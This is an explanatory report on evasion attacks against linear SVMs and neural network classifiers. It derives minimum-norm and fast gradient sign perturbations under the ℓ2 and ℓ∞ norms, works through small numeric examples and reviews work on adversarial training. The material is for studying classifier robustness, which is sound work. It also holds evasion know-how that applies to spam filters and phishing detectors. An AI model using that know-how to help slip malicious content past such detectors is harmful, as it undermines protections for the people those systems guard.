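# Evasion attacks on linear SVMs and neural networks, compared by norm and geometric intuition

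## What an evasion attack is and how its size is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or images of handwritten digits into 0 to 9. In an evasion attack, someone slightly alters an input so that a trained classifier puts it in the wrong class. The attacker changes only the input, not the training data or the classifier. For example, a spammer might pad a message with harmless words to get it past a spam filter. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) gives another example, in which the grey values in a picture of a handwritten 7 were shifted until a program read it as a 9.

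*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attack taxonomy, defines evasion attacks as modifications of test samples that create adversarial examples. These are inputs that stay similar to the original under some measure of distance but change the model's prediction as the attacker wishes. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. With only two classes, there is no difference. The definition doesn't specify the measure of distance, though the choice matters a good deal.

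The idea of evasion attacks is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on linear classifiers in spam filters, one by Dalvi and co-authors and one by Lowd and Meek. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could produce adversarial examples by following gradients. Szegedy and co-authors attacked deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first came out in 2013, used one method to attack both support vector machines and small neural networks, so the comparison between the two kinds of classifier is about as old as gradient attacks.

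These attacks are white-box: the attacker knows the classifier and all its parameters. Few real attackers have this knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues justify the assumption as a test against the worst case, but they also describe a study by Apruzzese and co-authors that shows how far typical attacks can be from that worst case. The study found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. White-box attacks are therefore better read as measurements of how fragile a classifier is than as descriptions of what criminals do.

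### Scores, boundaries and gradients

The classifiers in this report take an input x, which is a list of d numbers called features. A 28 × 28 pixel grey image, for example, has d = 784. The classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores are equal. With two classes, a single function f is enough. The classifier picks one class when f(x) is positive and the other when it is negative, and the boundary is where f(x) = 0.

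In a linear support vector machine, or linear SVM, the score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the bias:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A linear SVM's boundary is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane (the flat equivalent in higher dimensions) with more. Many hyperplanes can usually separate the same training data. The University of Waterloo lecture note *Support Vector Machines (SVM)* defines the SVM as the separating hyperplane that maximises the margin, which is the smallest distance from the data to the hyperplane.

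Real data seldom separate cleanly, so a working SVM trades the margin against training errors. Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía (2020) give the standard objective as half the squared length of w plus a constant C times the training error. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 and the usual choice of error, the SVM minimises

½‖w‖₂² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The term under the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a training point on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, and it grows in a straight line as the point slides towards the boundary and past it. (Bhagoji and colleagues print this loss with a minus sign missing.)

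To classify ten digits, the one-versus-rest method trains ten such functions, each to tell one digit from the other nine, and picks the digit whose function gives the highest value. Bhagoji and colleagues used this method through LinearSVC, a routine in the Python library scikit-learn. The boundary between any two digits is still flat, because the difference of two linear functions is linear.

A neural network also starts from weighted sums, but it passes each sum through a nonlinear function and feeds the results into further weighted sums. The main network in the same experiments has two hidden layers of 100 units each and uses the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as the nonlinear function. Its output layer turns ten scores into ten probabilities. The sigmoids make the scores curved functions of the input, so the boundary is generally curved too.

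Training lowers a loss J(x, y), which measures how badly the network does on input x with true class y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. During training, backpropagation efficiently computes how J changes with each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same procedure to compute how J changes with each input feature. The result is the input gradient, ∇J, a vector with one entry per feature.

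For a linear score the gradient is simply w, at every input. Biggio and colleagues also work it out for a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a single output g between 0 and 1:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ) vₖᵢ

Here aₖ is the output of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from feature i to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the output. The weights are constants, but g and every aₖ depend on x, so the gradient's direction and length change as soon as the input does. This is most of the reason networks are harder to attack well than linear SVMs, although attacking them badly is easy.

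### Two problems an attacker can pose

Write δ for the perturbation, the vector that the attacker adds to x. A minimum-norm attack solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: x + δ gets a different label from x

A fixed-budget attack solves another:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars denote a norm, which is a measure of size, and ε is the budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still sorts evasion attacks into these two families, and adds the condition that x + δ must remain a legal input, with every feature between 0 and 1. The derivations below ignore that condition, so they can understate the change an attacker needs when an input is near the edge of the legal range.

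The choice between the two problems depends on the purpose of the attack. Biggio and colleagues were concerned with security. They point out that a defender can stop a sample that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold a little, so a sensible attacker goes as deep into the wrong class as the allowed distance permits. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) wanted to measure robustness in *DeepFool*, and they define a classifier's robustness at an input as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

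If minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks worked perfectly, it would hardly matter which one was used to count mistakes. A budget of ε would fool exactly the inputs within ε of the boundary, so the minimum distances would give the success rate at any budget. Attacks on neural networks are imperfect, so their results are only bounds. The perturbation found by a minimum-norm attack may be larger than the true minimum, and if a fixed-budget attack fools 60% of inputs, a better attack might fool more.

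The constraint in the minimum-norm problem is a yes-or-no condition with no slope to follow. *AttackBench* (2024) points out that gradient descent cannot handle it directly, so attacks have to replace it with something smoother. The fixed-budget problem has a smooth objective, but the loss is only a proxy for whether the predicted label is wrong, and a wrong answer can have a lower loss than a right one. For example, if a network gives the true digit a probability of 0.30 and no other digit more than 0.10, its answer is right and its loss is about 1.20. If it instead gives the true digit 0.45 and another digit 0.55, the loss drops to about 0.80, but the answer is wrong.

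### Measuring the perturbation

Two norms dominate this literature. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few features a lot if the others change very little. An ℓ∞ budget sets the same limit on the change to each feature, and changing one feature less doesn't allow a larger change to another. In two dimensions, the perturbations within an ℓ2 budget fill a disc, and those within an ℓ∞ budget fill a square.

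Neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ is inherently the right measure of an attacker's effort. Biggio and colleagues say that the distance should reflect the effort of changing the sample, which for a spammer might be the number of words altered. They also note that an attacker can add content to a malicious PDF file but cannot feasibly remove it. For images, people usually want the norm to track what a viewer would notice, and whether ℓ2 or ℓ∞ does that better depends on human vision.

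For any perturbation of d features the two norms satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

This holds because the sum of squares inside the ℓ2 norm is at least its largest term, ‖δ‖∞², and at most d times that term, since it has d terms. Taking square roots gives both halves of the inequality. The left half is an equality when only one feature changes, and the right half is an equality when all features change by the same amount.

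The ℓ2 length of a perturbation lies between its ℓ∞ size and √d times that size, where d is the number of features, so the range widens as d grows. For a 784-pixel digit, √d is 28, so a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 can have an ℓ2 length anywhere from 0.1 to 2.8. A statement such as "the attack succeeds at ε = 0.1" is therefore incomplete without the norm.

### The shortest way to a flat boundary

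All the attacks rest on one calculation. Take a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and add δ to the input. The score becomes

f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ

so the attacker only has to care about w·δ. Suppose the score is positive and the attacker wants to push it down as far as a budget ε allows.

Under ℓ2, w·δ equals ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The lowest value is −ε‖w‖₂, and the attacker reaches it by pointing δ straight against w and using the full length:

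δ = −ε · w/‖w‖₂

Under ℓ∞ each feature has its own allowance, so the attacker can treat the features one at a time. The term wᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to wᵢ, and it then contributes −ε|wᵢ|. The best step and the total drop are

δ = −ε · sign(w), with w·δ = −ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = −ε‖w‖₁

where sign(w) replaces each weight by +1 or −1 (or 0, if the weight is 0). The sum of absolute values ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm. A feature with a tiny weight moves just as far as one with a huge weight, because moving it costs nothing extra.

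In both cases, the largest possible change in the score is ε times a norm of w, the *dual* of the norm that limits δ. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value of |w·δ| when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. So ℓ2 is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1.

The distance to the boundary follows at once. The attacker needs a drop of |f(x)|, and each unit of budget buys a drop equal to the dual norm of w, so

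distance from x to the boundary = |f(x)| / (dual norm of w)

If the score starts negative, the same steps apply with the sign reversed. The step lands exactly on the boundary, where the scores tie, so any overshoot changes the label. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed formula for projecting a point onto a plane in an arbitrary norm, years before anyone spoke of adversarial examples. In the attack literature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present the result and derive the versions for other norms from Hölder's inequality, the general rule behind the two calculations above.

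In an example with two features, the score is f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the input is x = (2, 1), so its score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The weight vector is w = (3, 4), with ‖w‖₂ = 5 and ‖w‖₁ = 7.

The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 5/5 = 1. The step −(0.6, 0.8) covers that distance and leads to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. The ℓ∞ distance is 5/7, or about 0.714. Lowering both features by that amount leads to about (1.286, 0.286), where the score is again 0.

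Now measure each step in the other norm:

| Step | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Along w: −(0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Along sign(w): −(0.714, 0.714) | 1.01 | 0.714 |

Each step is shorter than the other when measured in its own norm. The differences are small here because there are only two features and the weights, 3 and 4, are nearly equal. In general, the sign step's ℓ2 length is √d · ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times that of the best ℓ2 step. This factor is 1 if all the weights have the same size, and it approaches √d if one weight is far larger than the rest but none is zero. On a 784-pixel image, the sign step can therefore be nearly 28 times as long as the best ℓ2 step.

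By this formula, a training point with a score of 1 lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so an SVM keeps its ℓ2 margin wide by keeping ‖w‖₂ small. Its training objective therefore already includes a defence of the training points against ℓ2 attacks. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* states more generally that, for data a hyperplane can separate, the most robust linear classifier is the one with the smallest norm. Defending against ℓ∞ attacks in the same way would require shrinking ‖w‖₁, which the standard SVM does not do.

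*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that, for a single linear boundary, changing the norm only rescales the budget by a constant. In the example, every point of the plane, not just (2, 1), has an ℓ∞ distance equal to 5/7 of its ℓ2 distance, so if one point is farther from the boundary than another in one norm, it is also farther in the other. With a curved boundary, this ratio can vary. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) constructs points on both sides of a parabola that all lie at the same ℓ2 distance from it but at varying ℓ∞ distances, and concludes that linear classifiers are not enough for understanding robustness in general. Intuitions from linear SVMs may therefore not carry over to networks.

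People do carry them over, though, and the vehicle is the first-order approximation. Close to x a smooth loss behaves almost like a linear function:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇J · δ

Replacing w with ∇J in the calculation above gives the step that most increases the approximated loss. Under ℓ2 this step is ε∇J/‖∇J‖₂, the fast gradient attack, and under ℓ∞ it is ε · sign(∇J), the fast gradient sign attack. The formulas are exact at any distance for a linear score, but for a network they are exact only for the linear approximation, whose accuracy at a given ε depends on how much the loss curves over the step.

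### Four attacks and their intuitions

Bhagoji and colleagues set four attacks side by side in 2017, while testing a defence that simplifies the data before training. Their summary, slightly reworded, is a convenient list of claims to examine:

| Attack | Classifier | Norm | Intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal attack on linear SVMs | Linear SVM | ℓ2 | Move towards the classifier's boundary |
| Fast gradient | Neural network | ℓ2 | Approximate, to first order, the direction of the smallest perturbation |
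| Fast gradient sign | Neural network | ℓ∞ | Changing every pixel by the same amount is a better model of perception |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack | Neural network | ℓ2 | Optimise repeatedly over a relaxed form of the minimisation problem |

The norm column doesn't show whether an attack minimizes the norm or fixes it in advance. The attack on linear SVMs and the Carlini–Wagner attack try to make the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation small, while the fast gradient and fast gradient sign attacks take ε as given and perturb the input by that full amount. Bhagoji and colleagues introduced the fast gradient attack as a variant of fast gradient sign so that they could compare networks with SVMs under the same norm. The fast gradient attack is still a single step along the gradient, though, and does not search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

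The table's intuitions are of different kinds. "Move towards the boundary" summarises a theorem, once we know which of several boundaries is nearest. The entry for the fast gradient attack conflates the two attack problems. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, but it is the direction of the smallest perturbation only if it points at the nearest piece of the boundary. The entry for fast gradient sign is based on human vision, which the derivation above did not use. The sign appeared there because it gives the best step for a linear function under an ℓ∞ budget. The Carlini–Wagner entry describes a procedure but doesn't establish how close that procedure comes to the true minimum.

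## The smallest change that fools a linear SVM

With two classes, a linear SVM has a single boundary, and the shortest ℓ2 route to it runs along the weight vector w. The attacker makes the step just long enough to bring the score f(x) = w·x + b to zero:

δ = −f(x) · w/‖w‖₂²

This step projects x onto the boundary, so its length is the distance between them, |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. DeepFool, the attack on neural networks by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats steps of this kind.

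A digit classifier has ten classes, though, so an attacker who wants to "move towards the boundary" has nine boundaries to choose from.

### Choosing among several boundaries

Suppose class k has the score g_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, and the SVM labels x as y because g_y(x) is the highest score. A rival class k ties with y wherever

(w_k − w_y)·x + (b_k − b_y) = 0

This is a hyperplane, and there is one for each rival. The classifier assigns label y only to points on the correct side of all these hyperplanes. These points form a convex polyhedron, a region with flat walls that may be open on some sides. An untargeted attacker only has to move x out of the polyhedron through the nearest wall.

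The two-class calculation, applied to the difference between two scores, gives the distance to each rival's hyperplane:

d_k = (g_y(x) − g_k(x)) / ‖w_k − w_y‖₂

The attacker computes d_k for every rival, picks the rival l with the smallest value, and adds

δ = (g_y(x) − g_l(x)) / ‖w_l − w_y‖₂² · (w_l − w_y)

The scores in both formulas include the biases. For ten digits the whole attack takes nine divisions and a comparison, with no search.

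Some of the hyperplanes may not be walls of the polyhedron, because two classes can tie at a point where a third class scores higher than both. But the nearest hyperplane is always a wall. If a third class outscored y on the way there, the path would have crossed that class's hyperplane first, and that hyperplane would have been nearer.

This argument doesn't cover targeted attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues describe d_t as the minimum change that makes the SVM classify the input as t, but for a class other than the nearest, d_t is only a lower bound on that change. If the regions of three classes A, B and C lie in that order along a line, the scores of A and C tie somewhere inside B's region, so an attacker who wants an A classified as C has to move the input beyond that point.

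### An example with three classes

Take two features, the input x = (0, 0), and these three classes:

| Class | Weights | Bias | Score at (0, 0) | Gap to class 1 | ‖w_k − w₁‖₂ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 2 | (2, 0) | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Class 1 has the highest score and class 3 the second highest. But the boundary between classes 1 and 2 is nearer, because class 2 gains 2 points on class 1 per unit of distance, while class 3 gains only 1. The smallest perturbation is therefore (0.35, 0). Targeting class 3 would take a step of 0.4, about 14% longer.

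Bhagoji and colleagues include the biases when they define the classifier, but their printed attack formula omits them, replacing the score difference with (w_t − w_y)·x. At x = (0, 0) that product is zero for every rival, so the formula gives a distance of zero, as if the input already lay on both boundaries. Omitting the biases is correct only when the two classes have equal biases. The final form of the distance also lacks an absolute value. Even with all biases at zero, it is negative for a correctly classified input, so an attacker who took the smallest value would choose the farthest rival. These look like slips in the write-up, but the formulas don't show whether the code behind the measurements has them too.

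The correct formula also has a small problem, because it produces a tie, which need not change the label. At (0.35, 0) classes 1 and 2 both score 0, so a program that breaks ties by choosing the lower-numbered class still outputs 1. Rounding errors can also leave the computed point slightly short of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the example this gives (0.357, 0), where class 2 has the highest score, 0.014.

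If ties go to the original class, no smallest successful perturbation exists. A step of 0.35 fails, but any longer step in the same direction works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by counting a tie as a success. In practice, the overshoot makes the perturbation 2% longer than the true distance to the boundary, which hardly matters unless someone compares attacks whose perturbation sizes differ by a percent or two.

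### A shortcut that ignores the rivals

About six months after DeepFool, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, proposed a simpler attack on multi-class linear SVMs. It moves the input against the weight vector of the predicted class and takes no account of the other classes:

δ = −ε · w_y/‖w_y‖₂

(Their text describes the direction as orthogonal to w_y, but the formula moves along w_y, which is orthogonal to the boundary of that class's own SVM.)

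The shortcut is reasonable for one-versus-rest classifiers, where w_y is trained to separate class y from all the others, and moving against w_y lowers y's score as fast as possible. However, the label changes only when another class's score exceeds y's, and the other scores also change along the way. The shortcut and the projection agree for two classes whose SVMs are mirror images (w₂ = −w₁), but they generally differ when there are more classes.

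In the three-class example the shortcut isn't even defined, because the predicted class has the weight vector (0, 0) and the formula divides by its length. One might object that a zero weight vector is a freak case, but the trouble is more general. Add the same vector to all three weight vectors. At any given point all three scores change by the same amount, so every label stays as it was. The projection also stays the same, since it uses only differences between weight vectors. The shortcut does not:

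- If the added vector is (−1, −1), the shortcut moves the input up and to the right in equal parts. It reaches class 2 after a distance of about 0.495, which is 41% more than necessary.
- If the added vector is (1, 1), the shortcut moves the input down and to the left, away from both walls, and no budget is large enough.

When SVMs are trained separately, their weights can't shift freely like this, so real cases should be milder. Still, the direction of the shortcut depends on something that doesn't affect the labels, which is a bad sign in an attack.

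Papernot and colleagues recommend their method because it needs no optimisation, unlike the gradient descent that Biggio and co-authors used in 2013. Projecting onto the nearest wall needs none either, so it is hard to see a reason to prefer their method. It does work when ε is large enough. On MNIST, the standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues found that ε = 1.5 was enough to make their linear SVMs misclassify nearly all of the 10,000 altered test images.

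### The same attack under ℓ∞

For an ℓ∞ attacker the walls are the same but the distances differ. The dual norm of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, so

d_k = (g_y(x) − g_k(x)) / ‖w_k − w_y‖₁

and the best step, again with l as the nearest rival, is d_l · sign(w_l − w_y).

In the three-class example, switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ leaves the distances unchanged, because each weight difference has only one non-zero entry and so its ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are equal. If class 3 instead has weights (1, 1) and bias −0.6, its ℓ2 distance from (0, 0) becomes 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42 and its ℓ∞ distance becomes 0.6/2 = 0.3. Class 2 stays at 0.35 in both norms, so the best ℓ2 attack turns the input into class 2 and the best ℓ∞ attack turns it into class 3. With one flat boundary, changing the norm only rescales distances, but with several boundaries it can also change which one is nearest.

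In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) measured what the ℓ∞ step does to a linear SVM. They trained the SVM to tell 3s from 7s on three quarters of the MNIST images of those digits and tested it on the rest. Without an attack, it classified 98.20% of the test images correctly. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction, accuracy fell to 0%.

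An ε of 0.25 sounds larger than it was, since Marzi and colleagues scaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1. On the more common scale from 0 to 1 the budget would be 0.125, an eighth of the range from black to white. The collapse comes from the number of pixels: 784 small changes, all in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in score. Measured in ℓ2 the perturbation is not small at all: up to 3.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. (Marzi and colleagues call its direction orthogonal to the boundary, which is true only if all the weights have the same size.)

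The 0% figure may be partly due to pixel values that no real image could have. The formula for the attacked images adds or subtracts the full 0.25 at every pixel and does not clip the result to the range from −1 to 1. Most of an MNIST image is black background, already at the bottom of that range, so subtracting 0.25 there gives a value below −1.

### Where "optimal" stops holding

The projection is optimal if the attacker knows the classifier, can change every feature freely in both directions, and wants to minimize the ℓ2 norm of the change, but each of these assumptions can fail.

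**Limited ranges.** For the two-feature score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the input (2, 1), the best ℓ2 step was −(0.6, 0.8), of length 1. If no feature may fall below 0.5, this step is not allowed, because it lowers the second feature to 0.2. Stopping the second feature at 0.5 and leaving the rest of the step unchanged gives (1.4, 0.5), which has a score of 1.2, so the attack fails. The attacker must lower the first feature further to make up the difference. The best allowed step is −(1, 0.5), which reaches the boundary at (1, 0.5) and has a length of about 1.12.

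The general method is still simple. The attacker moves the input against w, stops changing each feature when it reaches its limit, and keeps lengthening the step for the remaining features until the scores tie. With several classes, the attacker repeats this for each rival class and keeps the smallest change.

An attacker who can add content to a PDF file but not remove it can only increase feature values. This is a special case of limited ranges, and it may rule out an attack altogether. At (2, 1), both weights and the score are positive, so every useful change is a decrease, and the attacker can't cross the boundary at any budget. In the three-class example, the same restriction makes no difference because the best step was already an increase.

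**The ℓ1 norm.** Ten years before DeepFool, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured attacks on spam filters by the sum of the absolute changes to the features, with each change weighted by how hard the feature is to alter. If all features are equally hard to alter, this is the ℓ1 norm, whose dual is ℓ∞. The smallest attack then puts the entire change into the feature with the largest absolute weight in the SVM. At (2, 1), that means lowering x₂ by 1.25 and leaving x₁ unchanged. This seems closer to what a spammer does when he swaps a few well-chosen words than the ℓ∞ attack, which changes every feature a little.

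Marzi and colleagues put a filter in front of their SVM that kept only the largest 2% of an image's wavelet coefficients (numbers that describe the image as a sum of small local patterns). They retrained the SVM on filtered images and attacked it again with ε = 0.25. Accuracy was 97.31% against a step computed from the SVM's weights alone and 94.62% against a step that also took the filter into account. The filter makes the combined system nonlinear, so neither step is guaranteed to be the most damaging. The second step also assumes that the filter keeps the same coefficients after the attack as before. A different attack could therefore lower accuracy below 94.62%.

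Lowd and Meek's attacker could not see the filter's weights and had to work them out by asking it for labels. In a related attack by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker trains a substitute model and attacks that, hoping the result also fools the real target. The smallest perturbation that fools the substitute is a poor choice here, because it stops just past the substitute's boundary, and the target's boundary may lie a little further on.

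The approach works well when the budget is large. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. According to Amazon's documentation, it was a multinomial logistic regression, which also has flat boundaries. They obtained 800 labels from it, trained their own logistic regression on them, and used the fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.3 on their model. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the resulting images.

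They also found that adversarial examples transfer less readily between linear SVMs trained on different data than between logistic regressions, where more than 94% transferred. They suggest that the SVM's wide margin may explain this. Another possible cause is that the SVM perturbations were smaller. The step against the SVMs had an ℓ2 length of 1.5, while a fast gradient sign step with ε = 0.3 on a 784-pixel image can be as long as 8.4. They later raised the SVM's ε from 1.5 to 5 to match the perturbations by average ℓ1 size.

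### Penalising the weights as a defence

A small weight norm gives a linear SVM a wide margin. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, turned this observation into an exact equivalence. They imagine an adversary who moves the training points, shifting point i by δᵢ, with one budget c for the whole training set:

‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_m‖ ≤ c

The trainer wants the classifier with the lowest total hinge loss after the adversary has done its worst. Xu and co-authors prove that this classifier is the one that minimises

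c · (dual norm of w) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

on the original, undisturbed points. Training against ℓ2 perturbations therefore amounts to penalising ‖w‖₂, and training against ℓ∞ perturbations amounts to penalising ‖w‖₁.

In the proof, moving a point by one unit raises its hinge loss by at most the dual norm of w, so a budget of c can add at most c times that norm. The adversary reaches this bound by using the whole budget on a point that is already on the wrong side, because that point's loss is on the rising part of the hinge. An adversary who may move only one point can therefore do as much harm as one who may spread the same budget over all of them.

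This is why the theorem requires training data that no hyperplane can separate, which guarantees a misclassified point to push. If the data are separable and all the scores are comfortably above 1 in size, a small disturbance adds no loss, but the penalty on the weights is still positive. The penalised objective is then only an upper bound on the worst case.

The theorem also uses the plain norm of w, whereas the standard SVM penalises half its square. The two problems have the same solutions for suitable constants. Setting the derivatives equal shows that a standard SVM with constant C and a non-zero solution w corresponds to a total budget of c = ‖w‖₂/C. If C = 1, ‖w‖₂ = 2 and there are 10,000 training images, the adversary has a total budget of 2. That is 0.0002 per image if shared equally, whereas Papernot and colleagues used a step of 1.5 on every image.

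So it is true that an ordinary SVM trains against perturbations, but this says little about evasion attacks. Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget on purpose, because they had noise in mind and wanted to explain why SVMs do well on new data. They regard a separate budget for each point as too pessimistic for that. An evasion attacker, however, doesn't have to save on one input to afford another, so the pessimistic version is the right one here. It puts the penalty inside each point's loss:

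Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ε · (dual norm of w))

Now the penalty matters only for points within reach of the margin, and a point far on the correct side contributes nothing.

### Recent work on training linear models against attacks

Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has perturbed. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) reports that researchers had studied it extensively in linear models over the preceding five years, partly because these models offer a tractable way to study deep networks.

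Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, examine how the budget is divided. They study linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, so their formulas don't carry over directly to SVMs. If each of n points has its own budget δ, the worst-case squared loss is the average of

(|error on point i| + δ · dual norm of the weights)²

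If the points share a budget whose root mean square is δ, the penalty moves outside the average:

(root mean square error + δ · dual norm of the weights)²

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the second expression gives a known method, the square-root Lasso. Stefansson and colleagues also cover a family of budgets between these two. Their shared budget allows a stronger attack than the per-point budget, because the adversary can still move every point by δ but can also move some points further. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the shared budget is the weaker one, because the whole training set gets only what a single point would otherwise have. Whether a shared budget is stronger therefore depends on how the total grows with the number of points.

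For classification, Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analyse logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks of size c. The loss for each point is

ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + c‖w‖₁))

which again has the penalty inside. They assume that the data remain separable even after the worst attack. Under this assumption they prove that gradient descent with any constant step size gradually turns w towards the direction that a maximum-margin classifier would choose if every training point were a solid cube reaching c to each side. Earlier proofs needed step sizes too small for practical use.

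One of their datasets makes the effect easy to see. It has two points of the same class, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), no bias, and c = 1/4. Ordinary maximum-margin training gives weights in the direction (2, 1). Adversarial training gives (1, 0) and ignores the second feature, because an attacker can reduce that feature to zero at the first point. The distance from the boundary to the nearest training point changes as follows:

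| Training | Direction of w | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (2, 1) | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The adversarially trained classifier is harder to fool in ℓ∞ and easier to fool in ℓ2.

It also gets there very slowly. Feng and Paudice prove that on this dataset the error in the direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t after t steps. If that rate already holds after a million steps, the error is still about 0.19, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary maximum-margin direction.

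## The fast gradient sign attack on neural networks

A neural network has no fixed weight vector to step along, so an attacker who wants a simple formula needs a substitute. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the input gradient and called the result the fast gradient sign method (FGS, also FGSM). It needs one gradient and one addition, whereas the numerical search that Szegedy and co-authors had earlier used to find adversarial examples was too slow to repeat throughout training.

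### Deriving the step

Keep the network's parameters θ fixed, and take an input x with true class y and an ℓ∞ budget ε. The attacker wants to

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to: |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

The loss of a network is a complicated function of δ, so the attacker replaces it with its first-order approximation at x:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, where gᵢ = ∂J/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the ℓ∞ calculation for a linear score applies again, with gᵢ in place of wᵢ and the signs reversed because the attacker now wants a rise. Each feature moves by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, which gives

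δ = ε · sign(∇J), with a predicted rise in the loss of ε‖∇J‖₁

Goodfellow and colleagues write that they linearise the cost "around the current value of θ". Taken literally, this is the wrong approximation, because the attack keeps the weights θ fixed and changes the input x, so the expansion has to be in x. Expanding in θ shows how the loss responds to changes in the weights, which is what training needs. Their formula does use the gradient with respect to x, so only the wording is wrong.

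The approximation leaves out curvature, which enters through the next term in the expansion, ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The derivation does not establish how small ε must be for this term to be negligible.

### Where the step is exact

For two-class logistic regression, FGS gives the best possible attack at any budget. This classifier has the same linear score as a linear SVM, f(x) = w·x + b, but its loss is

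J = ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), with y = +1 or −1

and its input gradient is

∇J = −y · w / (1 + e^(y f(x)))

The denominator is positive, so the sign of the gradient is −y · sign(w), and the FGS step is −εy · sign(w). For a linear score, this step lowers y f(x) by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any step with ℓ∞ norm at most ε can. Since the loss rises as y f(x) falls, the step also produces the highest loss within that limit. Feng and Paudice analyse this worst-case loss, which has ε‖w‖₁ added in the exponent. Goodfellow and colleagues print it with y also multiplying ε‖w‖₁, which would mean that the attack lowers the loss when y = −1.

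The attack takes the best step available within its budget even when its first-order approximation of the loss is inaccurate, because it uses only the signs of the gradient, and those are the same everywhere. Suppose y = 1 and f(x) = 4.6, so the classifier is 99% sure of the right class, and the budget is large enough to lower the score by 6. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise from 0.01 to 0.07, but the loss actually rises to 1.62, more than 20 times the prediction.

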